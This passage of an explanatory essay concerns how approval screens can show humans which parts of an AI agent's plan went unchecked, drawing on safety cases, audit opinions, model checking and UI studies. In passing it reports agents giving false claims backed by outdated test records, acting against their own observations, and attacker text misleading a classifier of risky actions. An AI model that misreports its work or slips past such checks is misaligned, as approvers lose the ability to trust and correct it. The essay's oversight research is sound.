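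In a test on 18 lists, the rule hid five of 14 such flaws, including Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a common logging component. Treating unreachable components in the uninformative lists as "unknown", and multiplying their scores by 0.5 instead of zero, made all five visible again. The test only illustrates the problem, because raising the multiplier can never lower a score, and all five flaws were in one deliberately vulnerable program.

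The tool that wrote a list explained 41% to 65% of the variation in whether it had links, depending on how finely one distinguishes the tools, while the list's format explained at most 1%. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an extreme case. If a JavaScript project has no lockfile (the file that records the exact versions of its components), two of the three tools studied produce an empty list without an error or warning. A reader could wrongly conclude that the program has no components.

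A general quality score barely separated the two groups either. Across the collection, the median score was 6.40 for lists without the dependency field and 6.50 for well-connected lists. The score separated them better outside the automated project, but partly because one of its criteria rewards a declared dependency.

These results suggest that people will usually leave out a statement about gaps if it is optional. This is another reason for the checking software to record the status of each action in an agent's plan automatically.

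### Unfinished arguments in safety cases

In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, developers may write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw these arguments. As Adelard explains, developers break each claim into smaller ones until direct evidence can support them.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a separate mark for each kind of unfinished work. A small diamond beneath a claim means that it is undeveloped, so the author hasn't completed the supporting argument. A "to be instantiated" mark means that the text still has placeholders to fill in. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* describes an assumption as a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated.

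All three would be useful for the database move:

| Mark | A claim in the database move |
|---|---|
| Undeveloped | The new database holds every live record |
| To be instantiated | This step changes only [target] |
| Assumption | The email service sends each message only once |

A single "not checked" mark would hide the differences between these three claims. The first needs a check that nobody has made yet, and the second needs a result from an earlier step. Nobody plans to test the third, so the approver has to decide whether to accept it.

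A safety case author who looks only for supporting evidence may miss serious objections. The current GSN standard, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), comes from a volunteer group in the Safety-Critical Systems Club. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) explains that this version added a way to record challenges, and refers to earlier criticism of bias in safety cases. A dashed arrow connects an objection to the claim, evidence or link it challenges. If the objection succeeds, the author puts a cross over whatever it defeated. Objections can also be challenged.

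A written version for the deletion might look like this:

```
Claim: deleting the old database is acceptable
  Claim: the new database holds every live record
    Status: undeveloped
  Claim: the company can restore the old database
    Evidence: one successful test of the backup
    Challenge: the agent may be able to delete the backup
    Status of challenge: unresolved
```

The evidence for the backup looks good until the reader sees the challenge, which would probably never appear in a list of passed checks.

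Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby include the remaining doubts about a safety case in a method called Assurance 2.0. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single measurement can express how much confidence a safety case deserves, and proposes considering these doubts together with the supporting argument and the objections. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly treats residual risk as a separate perspective alongside logic, probability and the examination of objections.

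*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record several levels of objections, called defeaters, so that later readers can see both a doubt and the response to it. Developers must either answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that its risk is negligible. By that standard, a company could list "deletion not rehearsed" as a residual doubt only after showing that the risk is negligible, perhaps with a tested backup that the agent can't reach.

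A mark on one claim doesn't automatically change the claims above it, so someone who reads only the top of the diagram could miss that the argument below is unfinished. SCSC also emphasizes that GSN alone doesn't create a good argument, and that people still need to review and challenge the argument.

### Opinions on company accounts

Auditing goes further than GSN because a large enough gap changes the auditor's conclusion. An auditor may be unable to check something because records are missing or the company appointed the auditor too late to watch a stock count. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, the auditor's response depends on whether the errors the gap could conceal would be material, meaning large enough to affect readers' decisions, and whether they would be pervasive, meaning not confined to one part of the accounts.

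| What the auditor found | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence, and possible errors are material but not pervasive | Qualified, "except for the possible effects" of the gap |
| Too little evidence, and possible errors are material and pervasive | Disclaimer, which means no opinion |
| Actual errors that are material but not pervasive | Qualified, "except for the effects" of the errors |
| Actual errors that are material and pervasive | Adverse, which means that the accounts are not fair |

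The audit report also has to explain the reason for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The explanation matters because an auditor can issue a qualified opinion for either a gap in the evidence or a known error, and readers can easily miss the word "possible" that distinguishes the two.

In the database move, this approach would treat the emails and the deletion differently. Five badly timed emails would be embarrassing but wouldn't affect the rest of the move, so a reviewer could give a favorable opinion of the plan "except for the possible effects" of the emails. But deleting the only good copy of the records could ruin the whole move, so a reviewer with no evidence about the deletion would have to issue a disclaimer. The thirty passes wouldn't change that, because the opinion depends on how much harm the unchecked actions could cause, not on the percentage of actions that passed.

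Auditors also offer reviews, which involve less work than a full audit. A full audit aims for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and ends with a direct opinion on whether the accounts are fair. A review gives only limited assurance, and the auditor concludes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. That wording is accurate, but readers who don't know how little work a review involves may treat it as a full endorsement. An agent's report that "no problems were found" could mislead an approver in the same way.

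### Results that hold under a condition

A model checker is software that tries to examine every way a program could run. It may prove that the program meets its specification or find a case in which it doesn't. If it runs out of time or memory first, an ordinary model checker returns no useful result, even after hours of work.

In 2012, Dirk Beyer and colleagues proposed conditional model checking, which preserves a verification tool's work even when the tool can't finish. The tool returns a condition ψ and guarantees that the program meets its specification as long as the program stays in states where ψ holds. If the tool has verified everything, ψ is "true". If it ran out of time, ψ describes the part it verified. Developers can then give the rest to another tool, which doesn't have to repeat the first tool's work. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, combining tools this way could verify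 more and do it faster.

Suppose a model checker examines the script that copies customer records. Before the checker runs out of memory, it shows that the script never overwrites a record if no customer has more than 10,000 orders. The company could use a different tool to check the script for customers with more orders. Or it could search the live database, and if no customer has more than 10,000 orders, the result covers all the current data.

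A condition that states when a tool's guarantee holds is more useful than "75% verified" because it identifies the cases that still need work. It also has to be as broad as possible, because a tool could return the condition "false", which never holds, and its guarantee would be technically correct but useless. Real conditions may also be long logical formulas, so an approver would probably need a plain-language translation, which could introduce errors.

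### A ledger for checks on AI agents

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents. Its assurance ledger records each requirement, the system it applies to, the situations in which it matters and the evidence that would be enough. The evidence may need to show that the requirement holds in every run, that no violations occurred in a particular set of tests, or that the risk of a violation is below a chosen limit.

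The ledger then gives each requirement one of three statuses:

- **Established:** The evidence meets the standard set for the requirement.
- **Addressed but not established:** A suitable method is available, but the evidence doesn't meet the standard.
- **Unaddressed:** None of the available methods can provide the necessary evidence.

The second status can mean that the agent broke the rule, that the relevant situation never occurred in the tests, or that nobody ran the check. The ledger therefore gives a reason for each gap. An approver would need to see that reason to tell a failed check from one that never ran.

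For the database move, part of the ledger might look like this:

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 steps run without errors on last night's copy | Established | All 30 passed |
| The new database holds every live record before the deletion | Addressed but not established | The comparison is ready but can't run until the move is complete |
| Each customer receives the email exactly once | Unaddressed | The available checks can't see what customers receive |

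The first result applies only to the copy. Huang requires an additional argument before evidence from one system can count for another, so the company would need separate evidence that the steps will work on the live database.

### What a checker can't decide

Some requirements remain unaddressed because the available information can't settle them. Huang proves that a checker can be right every time only if situations that look identical to it have the same correct answer. This result extends Zhu and Chang's condition for sufficient evidence in ClaimReceipt to whatever a checker observes.

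Suppose two situations look identical to the checker but have different correct answers. The checker has to give the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. Conversely, if situations that look identical always have the same correct answer, a checker could in principle look up that answer in a table, though it may not be possible to build the table in practice.

This limit applies however capable the checker is. If the email service returns "accepted" whether or not the customer receives the message, even a much better AI model can't determine from that reply alone whether the email arrived. The company would need another source of information, such as a delivery record or a test account.

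The timing of a check also limits what it can do. A gate, which allows or blocks each action before it runs, can block the deletion until the databases match. But it can't make the agent copy a customer record that the agent missed, because blocking one action doesn't cause another.

### Forty-nine runs without a warning

Huang tested the ledger on 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent for a phone company, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and another AI model played the customer. Huang added the methods one at a time and counted the runs that at least one of them flagged.

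| Method added | What it looked for | Total runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | Failure to reach the required outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Violations of 19 company rules | 391 |
| Support check | Certain actions that contradicted or lacked support in the agent's own observations | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Signs that a run was likely to fail | 407 |

The early methods missed some obvious mistakes. In one run, the agent saw that a customer's contract had ended but restored the phone line anyway. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it ended with the required transfer to a human employee. The rule checker found this mistake and 29 others like it, 22 of which the benchmark had rewarded.

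In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data. It told the customer there was plenty left, then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. It had followed the rule to check usage before selling more data, so the rule checker found nothing wrong. The support check flagged the sale because it contradicted what the agent had just read.

The warning monitor contributed less independent evidence than its detection rate implies, because it had learned from the benchmark's scores. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark failed, but none of the 30 runs in which the agent wrongly restored a line. When Huang trained it instead on violations of the rule broken in those runs, it flagged 22 of the 30. Checks that learned from the same labels shouldn't count as independent evidence.

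No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but some may still have broken rules, because each method looks only for certain failures. Of the 407 flagged runs, six were flagged by the monitor alone, and some of those may be false alarms.

In all 456 runs, the agent followed the rule to make at most one tool call per message, but this establishes compliance only for these tests. Treating the 114 tasks as independent gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.6% on the rate of violations, by the same method that gave 9.5% for the thirty rehearsed actions. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which is too low because the four attempts at each task are related.

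Huang also replayed the 30 wrongly restored lines through a gate, which blocked them all. This establishes the rule for a system in which every such request goes through the gate and the gate has the relevant record. The original system still violates the rule. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

The ledger is at an early stage. Its 20 rules, one of which covers formatting and is left out of the flagged totals, are one interpretation of one company's policy. Huang used simple stand-ins for some of the methods. The ledger can't list requirements that nobody has thought of, but its entry for rules missing from the list, marked "unaddressed", at least reminds the reader that the list may be incomplete.

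### What regulations and official guidance ask for

Some official frameworks also require or recommend recording what remains uncertain. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organizations document the risks they will not or cannot measure, as well as those that remain after they have taken precautions. The framework doesn't prescribe a format, so a company could follow it with anything from a detailed ledger to a paragraph in a long report.

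The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. Providers must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output or stop it.

The Act's original text applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, so providers need to check which date now applies. Moving a customer database would probably not by itself make an agent high-risk. Even where the Act applies, it doesn't specify how to show an approver the unchecked part of a plan.

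The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a list of software components in their technical documentation. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, but Zięba-Kozarzewski points out that the Act doesn't require a field for how components are related. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement with a list that omits these relationships.

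### Which records change the verdict?

| Record | Names the gap? | Gives the cause? | Changes the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's component list | Yes, for each missing field | Only whether it is unknown or withheld | No |
| CycloneDX completeness value | Only in general terms | No | No |
| Undeveloped claim in GSN | Yes | Not necessarily | Not automatically |
| Challenge in GSN | Yes | Yes, as an objection | If the objection succeeds |
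| Qualified audit opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes, it adds an exception |
| Disclaimer of opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes, the auditor gives no opinion |
| Conditional model checking | Yes, as everything outside the condition | Not necessarily | Yes, it limits the result |
| Assurance ledger | Yes, for each requirement | Yes | Yes, for that requirement |
| NIST's framework | Asks for documentation | No fixed format | No |
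| EU AI Act | Asks for a judgment of residual risk | No fixed format | Yes, if the risk isn't acceptable |

When a gap is recorded but the verdict stays the same, readers must notice the gap and judge its importance themselves, which they often fail to do. Changing the verdict is safer, but doing so for every small gap would put a warning on nearly every plan, and approvers would probably start to ignore the warnings. Auditors avoid this by changing their opinion only when the possible errors are material. Under a similar rule, an unrehearsed action that only reads a file could appear in the detailed record without affecting the verdict, while an unrehearsed deletion would rule out a favorable one.

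## What should the approval screen show?

Nobody seems to have tested a complete approval screen for a partly checked plan. The one below, for the database move, draws on results from other kinds of display, but some of its design choices rest only on reasoning. In this example, the company has the controls described earlier, such as a backup the agent can't reach, and the rehearsal compared only the number of records.

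```
MOVE CUSTOMER RECORDS TO THE NEW DATABASE          Plan version 3

Actions rehearsed:               30 of 40  (30 passed, 0 failed)
Irreversible actions rehearsed:   0 of 6

NOT CHECKED, CANNOT BE UNDONE

[?] Delete the old database
    Cause:         Left out of the rehearsal
    Worst result:  Hours of downtime, and loss of any records
                   newer than the backup
    Next check:    Compare both live databases just before deleting

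[?] Send 5 emails to customers                     [Read them]
    Cause:         The email service has no test mode
    Worst result:  5 customers get a message at the wrong time
    Next check:    Read the text and addresses (nothing can test
                   the delivery)

NOT CHECKED, CAN BE UNDONE

[?] 4 steps with unsettled targets
    Cause:         The targets depend on earlier results
    Worst result:  Rebuilding the new database from the old one
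    Next check:    Review the targets once the 30 steps have run

PASSED

[✓] 30 steps of the move                           [Show all]
    Tested on:     Copy from 2 a.m. (13 hours old, 100 records behind)
    Compared:      Number of records
    Not compared:  Access settings, speed with live customers

[Approve the 30 steps]   [Ask for another check]   [Refuse]
The agent will ask again before the other 10 actions.
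```

### Why three marks and no overall tick?

Every item has a mark for passed (✓), failed (✗) or not checked (?). The screen shows the number of failures even when it is zero, so the approver doesn't have to guess whether a missing number means nothing failed. Leaving unchecked actions blank would be risky, since many people in the headline experiments assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check.

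*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applied a similar rule to messages between AI agents. When one agent claims that some tests passed, the receiving software classes the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim counts as proven only if the evidence comes from records that the agent making it can't write. Of 712 false messages in a benchmark, the software rejected 626, accepted 76 with a warning that something in them was unproven, and wrongly accepted ten. With only two verdicts, it would have had to treat those 76 as either true or false. The benchmark tested only software, so it doesn't show how people respond to an "unproven" verdict.

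A confidence score for the whole plan can't show which part is in doubt, so a harmless gap and a disastrous one can look the same. The score is also the agent's estimate of its own work, not a record of what a check examined. Yocco recommends this simpler signal in *Designing For Agentic AI*, for example as "95%" or a green checkmark. It is meant to make people look harder at doubtful plans, and it might do that.

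Yocco suggests judging such a score by how closely users' acceptance of plans follows it. A bad score could still do well on this test, because acceptance would match any score that users simply followed.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), programmers disliked being shown an overall score for a piece of AI-written code. They generally found it too coarse to help them locate errors, and one saw little difference between 80 and 90 percent. A green tick would give approvers even less detail than a score.

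### Numbers or words?

The screen shows "30 of 40" and "0 of 6" together because either alone would mislead. No experiment seems to have tested whether stating the denominator improves approval decisions, but there is good evidence on a related choice between numbers and words.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

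| What people saw | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 |
| The figure with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 |
| The figure with a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 |

The small drop in trust from adding a range was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was when the researchers combined the data from four of the experiments. In a later experiment, adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the figure seem less certain. In the fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article, a range made the unemployment rate seem slightly more uncertain without significantly reducing trust in it.

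These results favor "30 of 40" over "mostly tested" or "an estimated 75%". But van der Bles and colleagues studied whether organizations can admit uncertainty without losing trust, and an approver sometimes should lose trust. The verbal warning had the larger effect on trust, so words may be better for warning about the deletion. The mock-up therefore uses numbers for coverage and words for the worst result.

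Numbers also need context. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range didn't significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed, probably because people couldn't tell whether the range was large. Approvers could have the same trouble judging "ten unchecked actions" if the screen doesn't also show what those actions do.

### Charts with missing data

In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) tested how the display of missing values affects people who read charts. They showed people line graphs of tweets per minute over an hour, with up to 30% of the values missing, and asked which half-hour had more tweets on average. Some graphs left the gaps empty, and others filled them with estimates marked with colors, hollow points or error bars.

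People rated the quality of the same incomplete data at 3.60 out of 7 when the graph left the gaps empty, and at 4.53 when it filled them with estimates that had error bars and were connected to the rest of the line. But the graph's design had no significant effect on accuracy, which was about 74% with empty gaps and 77% with the connected estimates and error bars.

An approval screen could have the same effect if it filled the blank beside "Delete the old database" with a language model's prediction of the result. The mock-up leaves that space blank. If a company wants to show predictions, it should probably show them separately from the results of real rehearsals.

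*Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data* (Sarma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) later found a different result with scatterplots, which show each item as a separate dot. According to a summary in *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), people estimating an average were most confident when the chart left out the missing values. An average participant had a 64% chance of reporting at least moderate confidence with these charts, 52% when the chart included estimates of the missing values, and less than 52% when it also showed how uncertain the estimates were. Confidence in judging trends didn't differ significantly.

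One possible reason for the disagreement is that a missing value leaves a visible gap in a line chart but not in a scatterplot. If so, an approval screen is more like the scatterplot, because a list doesn't show a gap where an action is missing.

A count of the unchecked actions may not be enough. Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, asked 18 people to choose stocks using a scatterplot with incomplete data. Half saw a chart that hid the incomplete stocks and showed only how many there were. The other half saw these stocks at estimated positions with error bars. In the first group, six of the nine people had trouble working out what was missing, and all nine struggled to compare stocks. The second group followed their plans more consistently and didn't report significantly more mental effort. The study is small,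 but it supports listing the ten unchecked actions instead of writing "10 actions not rehearsed".

### Which gaps should come first?

The mock-up puts the deletion at the top, although the agent would carry it out last. The best evidence for this comes from Google, whose code-review software colors each line number to show whether a test has run that line. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a survey with 512 responses, in which developers generally found coverage useful.

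Google later tested whether these colors change what reviewers do by hiding them in about 29,000 randomly selected reviews and comparing these with a similar number of ordinary ones (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, *Productive Coverage*, 2024). Among reviews in which nobody tried to open the detailed coverage log, reviewers worked for a median of 584 seconds with the colors and 658 seconds without them. Showing the colors didn't lead developers to test more of the code, but coverage was already above 90% in most cases, so there was little room for improvement.

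The researchers suspected another cause, which was that the colors make every untested line look equally important. They built a tool that comments only on untested code resembling code that other developers usually test or that runs often, and that limits the number of comments to avoid overwhelming people. Without a comment, coverage of such code improved during 8% of reviews. With a comment, it improved 12% of the time when nobody clicked a feedback button and more than half the time when someone responded positively. One comment led a reviewer to ask for a test, which revealed a bug.

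People who click "Please fix" have already decided to act, so the figure of over half overstates the tool's effect. Only about one comment in ten got a positive response, but the average over all comments is still roughly 16%, twice the rate without comments. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) had already argued on Google's testing blog that "what's not covered is more meaningful than what is covered", and that people should judge whether each gap is acceptable.

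Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their main experiment that highlights have to mark the right things. Thirty programmers worked on three tasks, with up to ten minutes for each, starting from faulty code written by Codex, an early AI model for programming.

| Highlighted code | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 min | 38.3% |
| Parts the AI model had been least likely to write | 9.58 min | 30.0% |
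| Parts that other programmers had usually changed | 8.61 min | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the third kind of highlight than with the second, though the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The second kind often marked harmless choices, such as the name of a variable. One programmer called these highlights "noise" and ignored them. An agent's uncertainty about its plan might be an equally poor guide to which actions need attention.

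Highlights could also make people neglect everything else. There was little sign of this in the experiment, although it was too small to rule it out. With the third kind of highlight, 87.1% of the unhighlighted code survived unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all the code when there were no highlights. But the second figure includes the faulty parts, which people would change anyway. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the other parts survived about 87% of the time in both cases.

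### Cause, worst result and next check

Even the better highlights got only a neutral rating for usefulness. One programmer complained of not knowing whether to delete the highlighted code or add to it, and others asked for explanations. This feedback is the main reason the mock-up has three lines under each gap.

If the screen shows why part of the plan is unverified, the approver can see whether another check is possible. *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a line graph that does something similar. It leaves a gap where values are missing and adds an icon showing why.

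The screen should state the worst possible result so the approver can see why the unverified part of the plan matters. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, more facts about an action led to fewer harmful approvals. The stated result must reflect the controls the company actually has. Without a protected backup, for example, the deletion could permanently destroy every customer record.

How someone could repair the damage also matters. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface that labels an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A compensatable action can't be undone, but another action can make up for it. An email sent too early might be compensatable, since the company could send an apology.

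In a study with 37 people, users felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat interface. The agent's results were the same in both, so the extra trust didn't come from better work. A company should therefore test that each repair works before promising it on the screen.

### The age and limits of the rehearsal

The mock-up shows the copy's age (13 hours) and how far it has fallen behind (100 records). The second figure is probably more useful. *Approved Too Late* (2026) tested how often a verdict on an action changes if the system keeps running between the check and the action. After the same number of steps, the share of verdicts that had changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across five simulated systems. A rule such as "approvals last one hour" would therefore let approvals last much too long in some systems and expire needlessly early in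 others.

Old evidence can also mislead a careful checker. Ghosh's software accepted ten lies, all of this kind. In each one, some tests had passed and then failed after the code changed, and the agent cited the genuine but outdated record of the earlier pass.

The most important line under the 30 passed steps may be "Not compared: access settings". The steps appear reversible, but a leak of private data would not be. The approver should ask for access settings to be compared before approving anything. If the screen showed only a tick, without listing what the rehearsal compared, the approver would not know that access settings had been left out.

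### Would all these marks tire people out?

One objection to adding warnings is that approvers already ignore too many prompts and will ignore these too. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Approvers might instead become more likely to refuse harmless requests when they see the word "unverified", as some of the AI monitors that Hu tested did.

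The amount of detail should therefore depend on the possible harm. In the mock-up, the 30 passed steps share one entry, the four reversible steps share another, and the deletion has its own. The approver sees four entries instead of 40 and can open the rest if necessary. Five of the 18 people in the stock study asked for something like this, with details of the missing values shown only on request.

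*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar way to sort actions. Some rules always block certain actions, others always allow certain actions, and a person decides on the rest. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Under these rules, a quick log search would never reach the approver, even if nobody had rehearsed it.

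Sorting the steps makes the approver depend on the software that sorts them. If it wrongly classes a deletion as routine, the screen will hide the deletion inside a collapsed group. AWS recommends fixed rules for sorting, because text written by an attacker could cause a language model to class a dangerous action as harmless. Fixed rules can also be wrong, and someone has to maintain them. If the rules don't cover an action, a company could reduce the danger by treating it as irreversible until a person has classified it.

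Sorting by harm doesn't guarantee careful review either. In Yan's study, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter about them. Sorting by harm is a reasonable answer to the objection, but no experiment has shown that it prevents fatigue on a screen like this.

### Choices besides yes and no

An approver who can only accept or refuse the whole plan must either risk the deletion or give up 30 useful steps. Many tools offer more choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists some that let users edit an action before approving it and others that let them attach comments to an approval. Yocco suggests "Proceed", "Edit" and "Handle it Myself". These options help when the approver knows what is wrong, but an approver reviewing an unchecked action may only know that something is missing.

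The mock-up adds two choices and a pause:

| Choice | Effect on the database move |
|---|---|
| Approve the checked part | The agent runs the 30 steps and leaves the old database in use |
| Ask for another check | The agent checks the access settings on the copy and returns with the result |
| Pause for fresh approval | The agent stops after the 30 steps and asks about the four targets, then about the emails and the deletion |

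Partial approval is safe only if the plan can stop at that point without causing harm. Here it can, as long as customers keep using the old database and the access settings are right. It would be a bad choice if the 30 steps included switching off the old database and the other ten included switching on the new one. The screen should offer this button only when someone has confirmed that the plan has a safe stopping point.

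*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes staged authorization, in which the agent first gets permission to explore, then uses what it learns to choose a plan. If the plan needs more access, the agent requests it separately. For the four unsettled steps, the agent would, after exploring, request something like "repair these 12 records in the new database", which an approver can judge.

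Grouping related actions can limit the number of pauses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that several tool calls can carry out one decision, so a new call needs no new approval if it stays within what the user agreed to. The four repairs could share one request, and the five emails could share another. With the first approval and a separate request for the deletion, the approver would make four decisions for 40 actions.

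AWS suggests blocking the action by default if nobody answers the request. That would leave the old database running for another night, which costs little. An agent halfway through an urgent repair might need a different default, which the company should choose before the agent starts.

### An approval that covers exact actions

Someone who approves the deletion at 3 p.m. relies on the facts at that time. If the agent then changes the target, or a customer adds an order to the old database, the approval may no longer make sense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay, and notes that a tool call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth.

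*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to one exact result. The approval specifies the target, the permitted changes and what must stay the same. It can be used only once, and it lapses if the target, the values, the plan's version or the relevant state of the system changes. For example, if someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer allows the payment.

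An approval for the deletion might look like this:

```
Allows:        Delete the database "customers-old", once
Plan version:  3
Only if:       "customers-old" has stopped accepting changes, and
               "customers-new" matches it on every record and on
               access settings
Expires:       30 minutes after the comparison
Otherwise:     Stop and ask again
```

With this condition, the approver doesn't have to judge whether the new database is complete, because the software compares the two databases and stops at any mismatch. The old database has to stop accepting changes before the comparison, or a new order could make the result out of date within seconds.

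It is hard to decide which changes should cancel an approval. If any change to the live system cancelled it, a busy company's approvals would lapse almost at once, and people would get tired of renewing them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking too often leads users to grant broad permissions that the software remembers. If too few changes counted, an approval would remain valid after the facts behind it had changed. Someone who understands the task has to write the conditions for cancelling an approval. Even in EffectMatch's approval experiments, people wrote the task specifications by hand.

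Standing permissions need similar limits. AWS advises companies to tie each one to a specific command or resource, and either to exclude high-risk actions or to have someone reconfirm them regularly. A permission to "delete temporary files in this folder" could be sensible, but one to "delete databases" would defeat the purpose of the screen, because the agent could then delete any database without asking.

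### An experiment to test the screen

An experiment could compare three screens: a green tick with an overall score, a percentage with its denominator, and the full screen above. Each participant would use only one screen. Where possible, the participants should be people who approve database changes at work. They would receive a bonus that falls if they approve a faulty plan, refuse a good one or take too long.

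The plans should vary in how much the rehearsal covered and in what it left out. The most informative pair would set the count against the harm:

| Plan | Actions checked | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39 of 40 | The deletion of the only copy of some records |
| B | 30 of 40 | Ten actions that only read files |

Someone who relies on the percentage will prefer plan A, while someone who understands the gap should prefer plan B. If the full screen works, more of its users should choose B.

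Most plans should be sound, so that participants don't come to expect faults. For example, each participant could review 20 plans, two of which have a planted fault. One fault would be outside the checked part of the plan, such as a deletion that names the wrong database. The other would be inside it, such as a step that exposes private data but passed because the rehearsal compared only record counts. The second fault is essential because a screen that draws attention to unchecked actions could make people careless about the ticked ones.

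The main results would be the share of each fault that people catch, the share of good plans they refuse, and the time they take. The first two have to be read together. Suppose users of the simple tick refuse 40% of faulty plans and 10% of good ones, while users of the full screen refuse 60% and 30%. Users of the full screen catch more faults, but the gap between the two refusal rates is 30 percentage points in both groups, so the full screen would have made people more cautious without making them better at telling faulty plans from good ones.

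If each participant sees one fault of each kind, a study would need about 97 people per screen, or 291 in total, to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of faults caught, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. It would need about 390 per screen to detect a rise from 45% to 55%. The study by Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per screen, so it could detect only fairly large differences.

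As in the study by Hossain and colleagues, an extra screen could separate the effect of the layout from that of the information. It would list everything on the full screen in the order the agent would act. Yan's approach is also worth copying. Yan fixed the rules for excluding participants in advance and asked participants at the end whether each action that had gone ahead was what they wanted. That question would help distinguish people who missed a danger from people who saw it and accepted it.

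The experiment would still be a weak test of fatigue, because an approver might see far more than 20 plans in a month. A company could test for fatigue by occasionally adding a harmless fake plan with a planted fault to its real approval queue, with the approvers' consent, and tracking how many of these faults they catch over several months.
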